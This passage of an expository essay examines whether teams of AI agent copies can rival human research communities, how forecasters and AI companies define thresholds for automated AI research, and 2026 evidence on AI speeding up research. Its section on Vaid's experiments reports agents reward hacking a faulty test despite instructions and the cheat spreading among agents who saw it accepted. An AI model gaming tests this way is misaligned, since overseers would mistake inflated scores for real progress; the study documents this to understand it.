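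Larger teams were not always better. Wang and colleagues tried putting all 100 agents in one team on four of the tasks, and it did worse than ten teams of ten on every one, by 8 to 30 per cent. They explain this with a formula for the expected best score among *N* independent teams:

best score = μ + σ·a_N

Here μ is a team's average score and σ is how much scores vary. a_N measures the benefit of several tries, and is 0 for one try, about 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. On a machine-learning task, agents working alone averaged 52.1 with a σ of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a σ of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. One team of 100 gets one try, so its expected score is its average.

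The same study has some of the best evidence that many limited systems can compete with a more capable one. Wang and colleagues compared teams of the small model with five agents running OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same total price. The teams won on four of eight tasks. On the proof-writing task, for example, the money paid for eight teams, which scored 52.0 against the Sol agents' 47.9. This is encouraging for the patchwork idea, but the approach depends on a program that can pick out the best result, which much of AI research lacks.

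Teams can also be slow. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that teams wrote better programs than a single agent but took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long in one arrangement. Better work that takes longer could still improve each generation of AI, but it would not shorten the time between generations.

### Why copies are not specialists

People on a research team know different things, so they can learn from each other. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if agents all start with the same evidence, discussion cannot add information about the answer. Discussion can still help them use the evidence they have, since a model rarely gets everything out of a problem at once, but letting one agent think for longer can also do this.

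Suppose three people each see a different coin toss and want to know whether the number of heads is odd. They can be certain only if all three combine what they saw. Three copies of an AI system that all saw the same toss would still be guessing, however long they talked. Agents with different evidence must also share it and use it properly. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave agents different parts of the evidence, their debates led to worse results than picking one of the four possible answers at random.

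Shared blind spots matter most when one agent checks another's work. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors independently, only 1 per cent get past both. If the reviewers are copies that always miss the same errors, 10 per cent get through however many copies check the work. Real copies vary somewhat, as the spread of scores in Wang and colleagues' experiments shows, but the variety gained from adding more copies falls fairly quickly. Fifty separate agents achieved 81 to 100 per cent of the improvement that 100 did.

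Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much a group of identical models can gain from working together. A developer could train some of them differently to make them more like human specialists, but would have to pay for the training in each speciality.

### A cheat that spread

Agents that learn from each other can also learn to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions were to report such faults and not to write code just to pass the test. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated anyway. In teams whose members could see each other's earlier work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat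 marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat didn't fully stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid's two suggested explanations are that an "accepted" label may act as permission and that the cheat shows agents a method that works.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12 per cent were cheating by the end.

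In an AI laboratory, the equivalent might be a trick that raises a model's benchmark score without improving the model. If thousands of agents adopted it, the laboratory could mistake the higher scores for rapid progress and build its next model on that mistake. Vaid's results make this a realistic worry for any laboratory that lets agents share work and relies on automatic scores.

However, agents in these experiments could pass the test only by cheating, whereas real research problems usually have honest solutions. In most of the experiments, Vaid also planted the first cheat. The habit didn't last in the networks, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. The model also mattered a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. People also imitate colleagues who get away with breaking rules. Vaid didn't compare teams of copies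 with people or with teams of different models, so the experiments can't show that copies are especially prone to this kind of imitation.

### What copies can share

There is also a good case that copies could coordinate much better than people. Tomašev and colleagues, like Bostrom, expect copies of one model to have fewer conflicting goals, and add that AI agents can exchange information very quickly. Genewein and colleagues, who define superintelligence by comparison with large human organisations, imagine an AI chief executive that could talk to every employee. The organisation would need far fewer layers of management, so less information would get lost between them.

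Copies can also pool what they learn because, as Drexler notes, AI systems can download knowledge. Suppose 1,000 copies each spend a week on a different experiment, and the developer trains the next version on all their records. If the training works well, every copy of the new version starts with 1,000 weeks of experience, which a human researcher would need about 19 years to accumulate. The developer could also train copies as different specialists and then give each copy the others' skills, much as DeepSeek did when it merged its specialist models.

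But most agents today have fixed weights while they work. Until the next training run, they share what they learn mainly by writing and reading messages, and the number of tokens this takes rises quickly as agents are added. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, if questions and answers are equally long, a two-round debate between five agents uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers. With 100 agents, it uses as many as 5,150. Twenty times as many agents therefore use more than 250 times as many tokens, because each one reads what all the others wrote. An organisation of copies could use fewer tokens by limiting who reads what, as human organisations do.

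Sharing everything can also narrow a group's search, and faster communication would not prevent that. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that large groups, whether of people or of language models, tend to settle on one solution and stop exploring others. The forum that let a team of ten build on each other's discoveries is much like the shared record that spread cheating in Vaid's experiments. Wang and colleagues got the best results when agents shared their work within small teams but the teams stayed separate until a program chose the winner. Where no program can do that, someone has to judge which team is right, and another copy of the same model may share the teams' blind spots.

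## 2023 to 2026: where developers and forecasters set the bar

Forecasters who predict when superintelligence will arrive have to define it, and companies that promise extra precautions for dangerous models have to say which models they mean. Most do this by comparing AI with people, so they have to choose which people and how many, whether or not they explain the choice. Between 2023 and 2026 their choices ranged from one beginner to tens of thousands of experts, and several of them later changed their standard.

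### From a median person to a whole research field

In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind set two bars that are very far apart. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as intelligent as one human, meaning it matches the median person at most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are.

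Their artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to surpass large groups of experts at virtually everything people do, whereas Good's machine only had to surpass "any man however clever". At a minimum, ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology, education and textbooks of 2010. It must also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. At ten times the speed, it would have to do better in one year than a group of 30,000 experts does in 300,000 years of combined work.

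An earlier Google DeepMind scale, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues published in 2023, also ended with a machine that outperforms every individual. Genewein and colleagues replaced the individual with a group because one superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel. With the bar this high, they don't have to decide whether such a system is one mind or many. They define the group's performance as the best that people could achieve, whether through a team of the ideal size or one brilliant person, so a badly organised crowd can't lower the bar.

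Genewein and colleagues limit the experts to 2010 technology so that better tools can't keep raising the bar. Otherwise, the experts could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues think ten years would not be enough to do this with 2010 technology. The history of AI partly supports this. In the decade after 2010, the field had steadily improving chips and got only as far as GPT-3, which was nowhere near superintelligence. But the fixed date also makes the comparison impossible to run. Nobody can assemble 30,000 experts who have forgotten everything since 2010, so someone would have to estimate what such a group could do.

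Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, "human obsolescence", which a system would meet once it did just as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. They rejected it partly because the bar could be much higher, since people working with AI might still add something long after the AI had surpassed any unaided group. They also thought it could mislead readers into thinking people would no longer matter, when someone would still have to direct the AI towards results people find worthwhile.

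They treat recursive improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, so an intelligence explosion would start somewhere between their two bars. An AGI in their sense might be unable to train a frontier model, while a system that matched an AI laboratory of 1,000 people could do so and still fall far short of their superintelligence. They acknowledge that a system at expert level in every field would also fall between the bars, but don't name such a system. Since they regard intelligence as a continuum, they see little need for exact boundaries.

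### A whole coding staff and the best researcher's judgement

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, set several bars within this gap. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) simulates AI research and predicts when AI will reach each one.

The first is the Automated Coder, which can replace a project's entire coding staff. To qualify, it must let a company with no programmers progress as fast as the company would with its programmers and no AI, while using no more than 5 per cent of the company's computing power.

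The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all the human researchers obsolete. It must qualify as an Automated Coder and also match the research taste of the project's top researcher. More precisely, it must choose and interpret experiments as well as a full research staff made up entirely of people as skilled as that researcher, using 1 per cent of the company's computing power.

The first bar, for coding, compares AI with a group, while the second, for research taste, compares it mainly with an individual, because the two skills help a laboratory in different ways. Programmers' work adds up, so the coding bar depends on how much the whole staff can produce. Taste determines how much the laboratory learns from each experiment, and the number of experiments depends on its chips. In August 2026, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated that a top researcher's experiments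 are worth about four times as much as a median researcher's. If a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a year, replacing median judgement with the best judgement would make those experiments as valuable as 400 median ones. Hiring ten times as many median researchers would not increase the number of experiments, or their value unless the researchers chose better ones by discussing them.

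This treats taste as a single skill at which one person is best. If the best judge of chip designs knows little about training data, the AI has to match the best person in each speciality.

The forecasters' earlier model set both bars much higher. A "superhuman coder" had to be as productive as a company would be if it had 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. The model applied the same two multipliers to researchers. The newer milestones drop them, so a forecast for the Automated Coder isn't directly comparable with an earlier one for the superhuman coder.

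In 2026 they also began to describe the milestones as choices a company might face. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI counts as an Automated Coder once a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By November, AI counted as a Superhuman AI Researcher once a company would rather have AI alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The earlier definition had compared AI with only the best researcher at the company.

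A reader of the AI Futures Project's April update objected that no company ever has to make this choice. The reader argued that either option would probably ruin the company until AI was well past the milestone, so nobody could tell when AI had reached it. One of the forecasters agreed that this was a weakness but replied that all the alternatives they had considered seemed worse.

People could also remain very useful after AI passes the test. Suppose a company's engineers could complete 100 projects a year without AI, AI could complete 110 without engineers, and together they could complete 300. The company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, but losing them would cut its output by almost two-thirds. Under the human obsolescence definition, the AI would not qualify until it could complete all 300 alone.

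Beyond these milestones, the project sets a bar that perhaps no human will ever reach. A "superintelligent AI researcher" must exceed the top human researcher by twice the gap between the top researcher and the median one, measured in standard deviations. If the top researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI must be 9 above the median, a level that about one researcher in nine billion billion would reach.

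The forecasters leave open whether an AI able to replace every researcher would set off an explosion. With the median settings in December 2025, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20 per cent longer than the last if taste were the only thing still improving. The doublings got faster in 38 per cent of the simulations. Outcomes ranged from superintelligence within months to an explosion that stalled until the company got more chips.

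### Dates that moved back and then forward

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its models gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for the superhuman coder. The December 2025 model moved this to about 2032, mainly to correct errors in the old model and only slightly because of new evidence. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research and overestimated how much early AI systems would speed up progress.

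Their forecasts for 2026 then moved the other way:

- In April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than either of them expected.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, brought their dates forward slightly. They had added two new methods, which extrapolated company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, and both gave dates close to the old method's.
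- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

The November forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The main reason for the change was METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 per cent chance. A surprise of that size is a reason to doubt the model as well as to bring the dates forward,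 and Lifland and colleagues had not yet worked out where the model had gone wrong.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about how to count a group's work. One of the project's methods extrapolates METR's measurements of task length. In April, Kokotajlo guessed that an Automated Coder would have to handle tasks that take a person one year, while Lifland's figure was 125 years. Lifland attributed part of the gap to how they each counted time on jobs that many people do in parallel. A job that 1,000 engineers finish in a month could count as one month or as 83 years. Using Lifland's figure instead of Kokotajlo's pushed the date back by 14 months.

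Other assumptions matter even more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model because changing one poorly known number, how quickly longer tasks get easier for AI to master, can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model does not separate research taste from coding, so it doesn't have to choose between a group and an individual. But without treating taste separately, it can't predict what happens after AI takes over the research, because that depends on how quickly taste improves.

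### What the companies promised to watch for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions for each. All three cover AI that automates AI research, but they set the bar at different levels.

In October 2024, Anthropic set a threshold at AI that could either fully automate the work of one entry-level remote researcher or dramatically accelerate AI progress. In March 2025, it split these into two thresholds. It defined dramatic acceleration as fitting two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one year.

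The July 2026 policy sets the bar at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress instead of twice the average, which makes it harder to reach. If progress averaged 10 points a year and its fastest sustained pace was 15, the bar would rise from 20 points a year to 30. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the threshold for automated AI research among the policy's changes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company replaced simple definitions with more detailed ones.

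OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, mostly described tasks. Its highest level included AI that could do AI research by itself, such as finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power that training needs. In April 2025, OpenAI switched to comparing AI with people and with the company's own past work. AI reached the "High" level if it helped OpenAI's researchers, relative to 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reached the "Critical" level if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 and kept this up for several months.

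In May 2024, Google DeepMind began by comparing AI with a whole organisation. Its lower level was AI that could, for example, triple the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading laboratory, and its higher level was AI that could run the entire research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. By September 2025, it had changed the lower level to a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, over the pace of 2020 to 2024. The higher level was now AI that could do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost. "Any team" covers every speciality, so this bar is close to the whole laboratory, though it doesn't clearly include choosing between teams or combining their results.

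Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, which Fortune (2026) also reports, does not require AI to outperform any person or group. A system that took 20 years to build its successor without human help would meet the definition, but one that made a laboratory ten times as fast and still needed a few people would not.

| Source | What AI must match or beat | Task | What crossing the bar is taken to mean |
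|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues, AGI | The median person | Most cognitive tasks | Human-level AI |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks | Superintelligence |
| AI Futures Project, Automated Coder | A project's whole coding staff | Coding | AI can do all the coding |
| AI Futures Project, Superhuman AI Researcher | A research staff with the top person's taste | AI research | Human researchers are obsolete |
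| Anthropic, 2024 | One entry-level researcher | The researcher's whole job | Stronger security is needed |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice the fastest pace before AI helped much | Improving AI capabilities | Early warning of risks from automated research |
| OpenAI, 2025, High | A mid-career engineer assisting each researcher | AI research | Stronger safeguards are needed |
| OpenAI, 2025, Critical | A superhuman scientist, or five times the 2024 pace | AI research | AI research is fully automated |
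| Google DeepMind, 2025, acceleration | About twice the pace of 2020 to 2024 | AI development | Stronger security is needed |
| Google DeepMind, 2025, automation | Any team working on AI capabilities | The team's whole job | Stronger security is needed |
| Anthropic, in Fortune | No human standard | Building a successor | Recursive self-improvement |

Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace of progress requires much more than doubling each researcher's speed. Some of the progress comes from adding chips, so to double the whole, better methods have to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about six to nine times. After several months at the faster pace the easy ideas are gone, and Cotra's rough estimate rises to ten times. She compares this to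 letting every researcher live through ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup by hiring any number of people.

A numerical bar can still be hard to apply. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the report added that the company had plausibly exceeded that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

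### A machine that can replace any junior researcher

Suppose an AI system can do the job of any junior researcher at an AI laboratory, at a lower cost, but cannot set the direction of research. It writes the code, runs the experiments and reports the results when it is given a question and a plan, but the questions it chooses for itself lead nowhere.

It clearly meets Anthropic's 2024 bar, which describes almost exactly this job. It probably also counts as an AGI for Genewein and colleagues, since a junior researcher's work involves reading, writing, planning and mathematics that the median person would find hard. But a system this uneven might fail at many ordinary tasks, in which case it would not count as an AGI by their definition.

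This AI does not meet the bars that require judgement about what to do next. It is not a Superhuman AI Researcher or a superhuman research scientist. It can't replace any team at Google, because each team includes someone who decides what the others should work on. People still drive the development of its successor, so it doesn't meet Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement. It is also a long way from outperforming tens of thousands of experts.

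Two other bars depend on how good the system is at engineering. An Automated Coder doesn't need to set research directions, but it has to replace the senior engineers who design large systems as well as the juniors. OpenAI's "High" level requires a system to help as much as an experienced engineer would. Giving every researcher 50 copies of a good beginner might help as much on routine work, but they may all get stuck on a problem that one experienced engineer would solve.

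Whether the system crosses the bars for the pace of research depends on how much of a laboratory's labour goes into setting direction. In a laboratory where that share is 40 per cent and juniors could do the rest, labour would be only 2.5 times as productive even if the system did its part instantly. By Cotra's reasoning, overall progress would then be about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, well short of a doubling. In a second laboratory, where setting direction takes up only 10 per cent of the labour, the same system could make labour up to ten times as productive, enough to double the overall pace. Under Anthropic's 2024 bar, the system would have counted as equally serious in both laboratories, but under its 2026 bar, it would trigger a warning only in the second.

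## 2026: what the results show about one system against a community

The AI systems of 2026 were as uneven as the hypothetical AI that can replace any junior researcher. They solved problems that whole fields of mathematics had failed to solve, yet none of the systems METR tested could design an AI evaluation that its staff found useful. What such results show about the two thresholds, outperforming one person and outperforming a community of specialists, depends on how people and AI divided the work.

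### Problems that whole fields had failed to solve

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the logic puzzle of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every setting can take 2^n steps. People had found faster methods, but the exponent still grew in proportion to *n*, and the hypothesis held that no method could avoid this. From about 2000, computer scientists relied on it to argue that many other problems were hard too.

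On 16 October 2026, an internal Claude model refuted the hypothesis by finding an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model produced 14 million tokens and had no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The proof is also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A model at OpenAI independently refuted the hypothesis at about the same time.

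One AI system therefore did what a research field had not, using about as much text as a thousand 10,000-word papers. But it drew on the field's knowledge, and the paper cites 92 earlier works. Most theorists also believed the hypothesis, so they had probably tried harder to use it than to refute it.

The refutation won't speed up any real computation. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that the algorithm in OpenAI's version simply tries every possibility unless a puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A system can therefore surpass a community of theorists without helping to build the next AI.

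OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, posted on 6 October, are a better test of breadth. An unreleased model wrote them, and they solve or make progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

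No mathematician could work seriously on 4,000 problems, or learn enough to start on most of them. Jones's burden of knowledge forces people to choose a narrow field, but this model worked across many. The manuscripts are therefore good evidence that one system can do the work of many specialists in parallel. But the problems were separate, so nobody had to combine the 372 results the way a laboratory has to combine its specialists' work to produce a model.

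Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, involved more back-and-forth. In August, an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound related to the hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going".

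The second attempt looks like the work of a small research group, although all its members may have been copies of one model. This attempt also went much deeper than the first, so it doesn't prove that the group made the difference. Sumner's encouragement may have mattered more than it seems, since he decided to carry on after 650 failures.

The full proof, released on 20 November, began with much more human direction. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The community that maintains Lean certified the proof the next day. Together, Alpöge and Claude had gone further on the problem than number theorists had in 167 years. It remains unclear whether Claude could have chosen the approach without him, so the proof is weaker evidence about one system working alone than the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis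 is.

### Why a laboratory is harder to replace

These results weaken one argument for the group threshold. Chollet and Vinding emphasised how much individuals depend on civilisation, but a machine that has learned civilisation's written knowledge can sometimes go beyond it within days. AlphaGo Zero had already outdone generations of Go players, but only at a game with fixed rules, whereas the 2026 proofs required knowledge from large parts of mathematics.

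But as in Go, a computer can check the result quickly, so a system can succeed even if nearly all its attempts are wrong. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. In 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is over 99 per cent, and a proof checker will find it. If each attempt were instead a new training method that took one day to test on all of a laboratory's chips, 5,000 attempts would take almost 14 years.

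A laboratory also needs many different things to go right. A system that solves one famous mathematical problem has outperformed the field's specialists even if it fails at 90 others, but a system that designs an excellent training method may still produce a bad model if it overlooks a fault in the data. People also chose the mathematical problems, most of which already had precise statements, while a laboratory's staff have to decide which problems to work on, often without knowing whether a solution would help.

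A system can therefore be better than a community at proofs and still be unable to run a laboratory. Evidence from AI research itself is more relevant.

### From eight times the code to twice the progress

Fortune reports that by June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. This does not mean that they did eight times as much research, since researchers also choose experiments, read results and talk to each other.

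The METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated what the increase was worth, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. He used a common economic formula:

U = M^β

Here *U* is how many times as productive each researcher becomes, *M* is how many times as much code they produce, and β is the share of their time they spent coding before AI. If that share was half, producing eight times the code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. AI may help with other work too, which would raise the figure. But AI tends to write longer programs for the same job. If Anthropic's programs became 1.83 times as long for the same job, the increase in code after adjusting for length was about 4.4-fold, and researchers were about twice as productive. Kwa's central estimate is that they were 2.5 times as productive.

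Kwa's calculation also provides some evidence of how much one slow task can hold up a laboratory. If research needed code and other work in fixed, equal proportions, even instant coding could only double the useful amount of code. Researchers would spend all their time on the other work, do twice as much of it, and need twice as much code. Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much, so Kwa concludes that the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research is probably at least 0.5. Tadepalli's 0.61 is consistent with this, although his figure covers all research tasks. Kwa's conclusion depends on researchers writing only code that is worth their time, and he admits that they may also write barely useful code, or write more because working with AI is fun.

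Even a large increase in each researcher's productivity speeds up a laboratory's research by less, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up research about 1.8-fold, and doubling the pace would require making them 3.5 times as productive. Computing power has been tripling each year, which by itself would multiply the pace of research by about 1.6 annually.

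This helps to separate AI's contribution from that of chips. Suppose a laboratory triples its computing power in the same year that AI makes its researchers 2.8 times as productive. Its research input rises about 2.9-fold, and AI accounts for slightly more than half of the rise on a logarithmic scale. The extra chips alone would have made the laboratory 1.6 times as fast, so a report of faster research is weak evidence of AI's contribution unless it accounts for them.

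In April, Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short of" doubling its progress, and that AI had mostly accelerated engineering rather than research judgement. METR's estimate for the year to October was already about twofold. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold gain from the company's internal models, close to the roughly tenfold gain she thinks a doubling requires. Under Kwa's formula, a doubling requires only a 3.5-fold gain, but unlike Cotra's estimate, the formula doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find or for the progress that comes directly from training on more chips.

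Staff reports can't settle which figure is right. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) thought the company's staff survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down by about 20 per cent. They were using much weaker AI and had less practice with it, but the trial shows that people can misjudge even the direction of the effect.

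### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR attributed most of Anthropic's continuing speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

A plausible rival explanation is that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 came from training models to reason, the same gain OpenAI had made a year earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, compares the companies' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this by doing research. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025.

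Epoch AI also found that capabilities began to improve faster at about the time reasoning models appeared. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new pace without accelerating further. If AI researchers are the main cause, each better model should speed up development of the next. One year of data is hardly enough to tell which explanation is correct.

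Some outside researchers doubt the companies' accounts altogether. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology says the big AI companies are jumping on a self-improvement "hype train". METR's access to internal data partly addresses this doubt, since its evaluators don't profit from Anthropic's success. Even so, the evidence supports the claim that people and AI together do research faster, but does not show that AI matches either a researcher or a laboratory.

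### OpenAI's record of prediction errors

A different kind of evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text before further training teaches it to solve problems. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of OpenAI's own code.

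Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these figures and found a sevenfold acceleration, from a fall of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 to one of 0.156 a year afterwards. Perplexity, a related measure, is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model chooses between. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year before the break and 14 per cent a year after it.

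AI systems doing research could have caused this break, but so could human research and computing power. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, that its model of about March 2026 then combined two years of human research, and that later models used computing power the company could have used earlier. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but thinks anyone who credits AI should first rule it out.

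The older models make this explanation more plausible. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The sevenfold figure may therefore be partly a comparison between a burst of work and a long pause. Ord has also suggested that the shape of the graph could be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

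Pretraining is only part of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve.

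The 2026 break does not appear in every measure either. The Epoch Capabilities Index and another index, MCI, show no matching change for OpenAI's models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. A model that predicts text better may not yet make such good use of a long chain of thought.

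Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. To replace the community that produced these gains, an AI would therefore have to find, filter and extract better data as well as invent better training algorithms. These were small experiments on public methods, so the balance inside a frontier laboratory could be different.

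### What still holds research back

Speeding up one part of research tends to create a backlog in another. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking.

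If a scientist with a 40-hour week put all seven saved hours back into the same work, she would get about a fifth more done. That is far less than the gains Anthropic's staff report. AI researchers may gain more because so much of their work is code, whereas a biologist still has to wait for cells to grow. Both figures are people's own estimates.

Judgement is another bottleneck. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but expect people and organisations to determine how quickly it has effects.

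Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested some of these open-ended skills directly by extending METR's measurements to longer and less clearly defined tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

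Designing evaluations is ordinary work at an AI laboratory, so it is a better test of the group threshold than proving a famous theorem. AI was failing at this work in the same month that Anthropic released the Riemann proof. But METR tested only public models, and a laboratory's internal models may be better.

Some research judgement is easier to check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. A laboratory could train AI on thousands of such comparisons, since it has records of which experiments worked. That might teach a model to choose between ideas people have already had, but it would be harder to teach it to propose an unusual idea that nobody has tested.

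AI researchers make a similar distinction. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were academics, and the others came from industry and nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the results described above.

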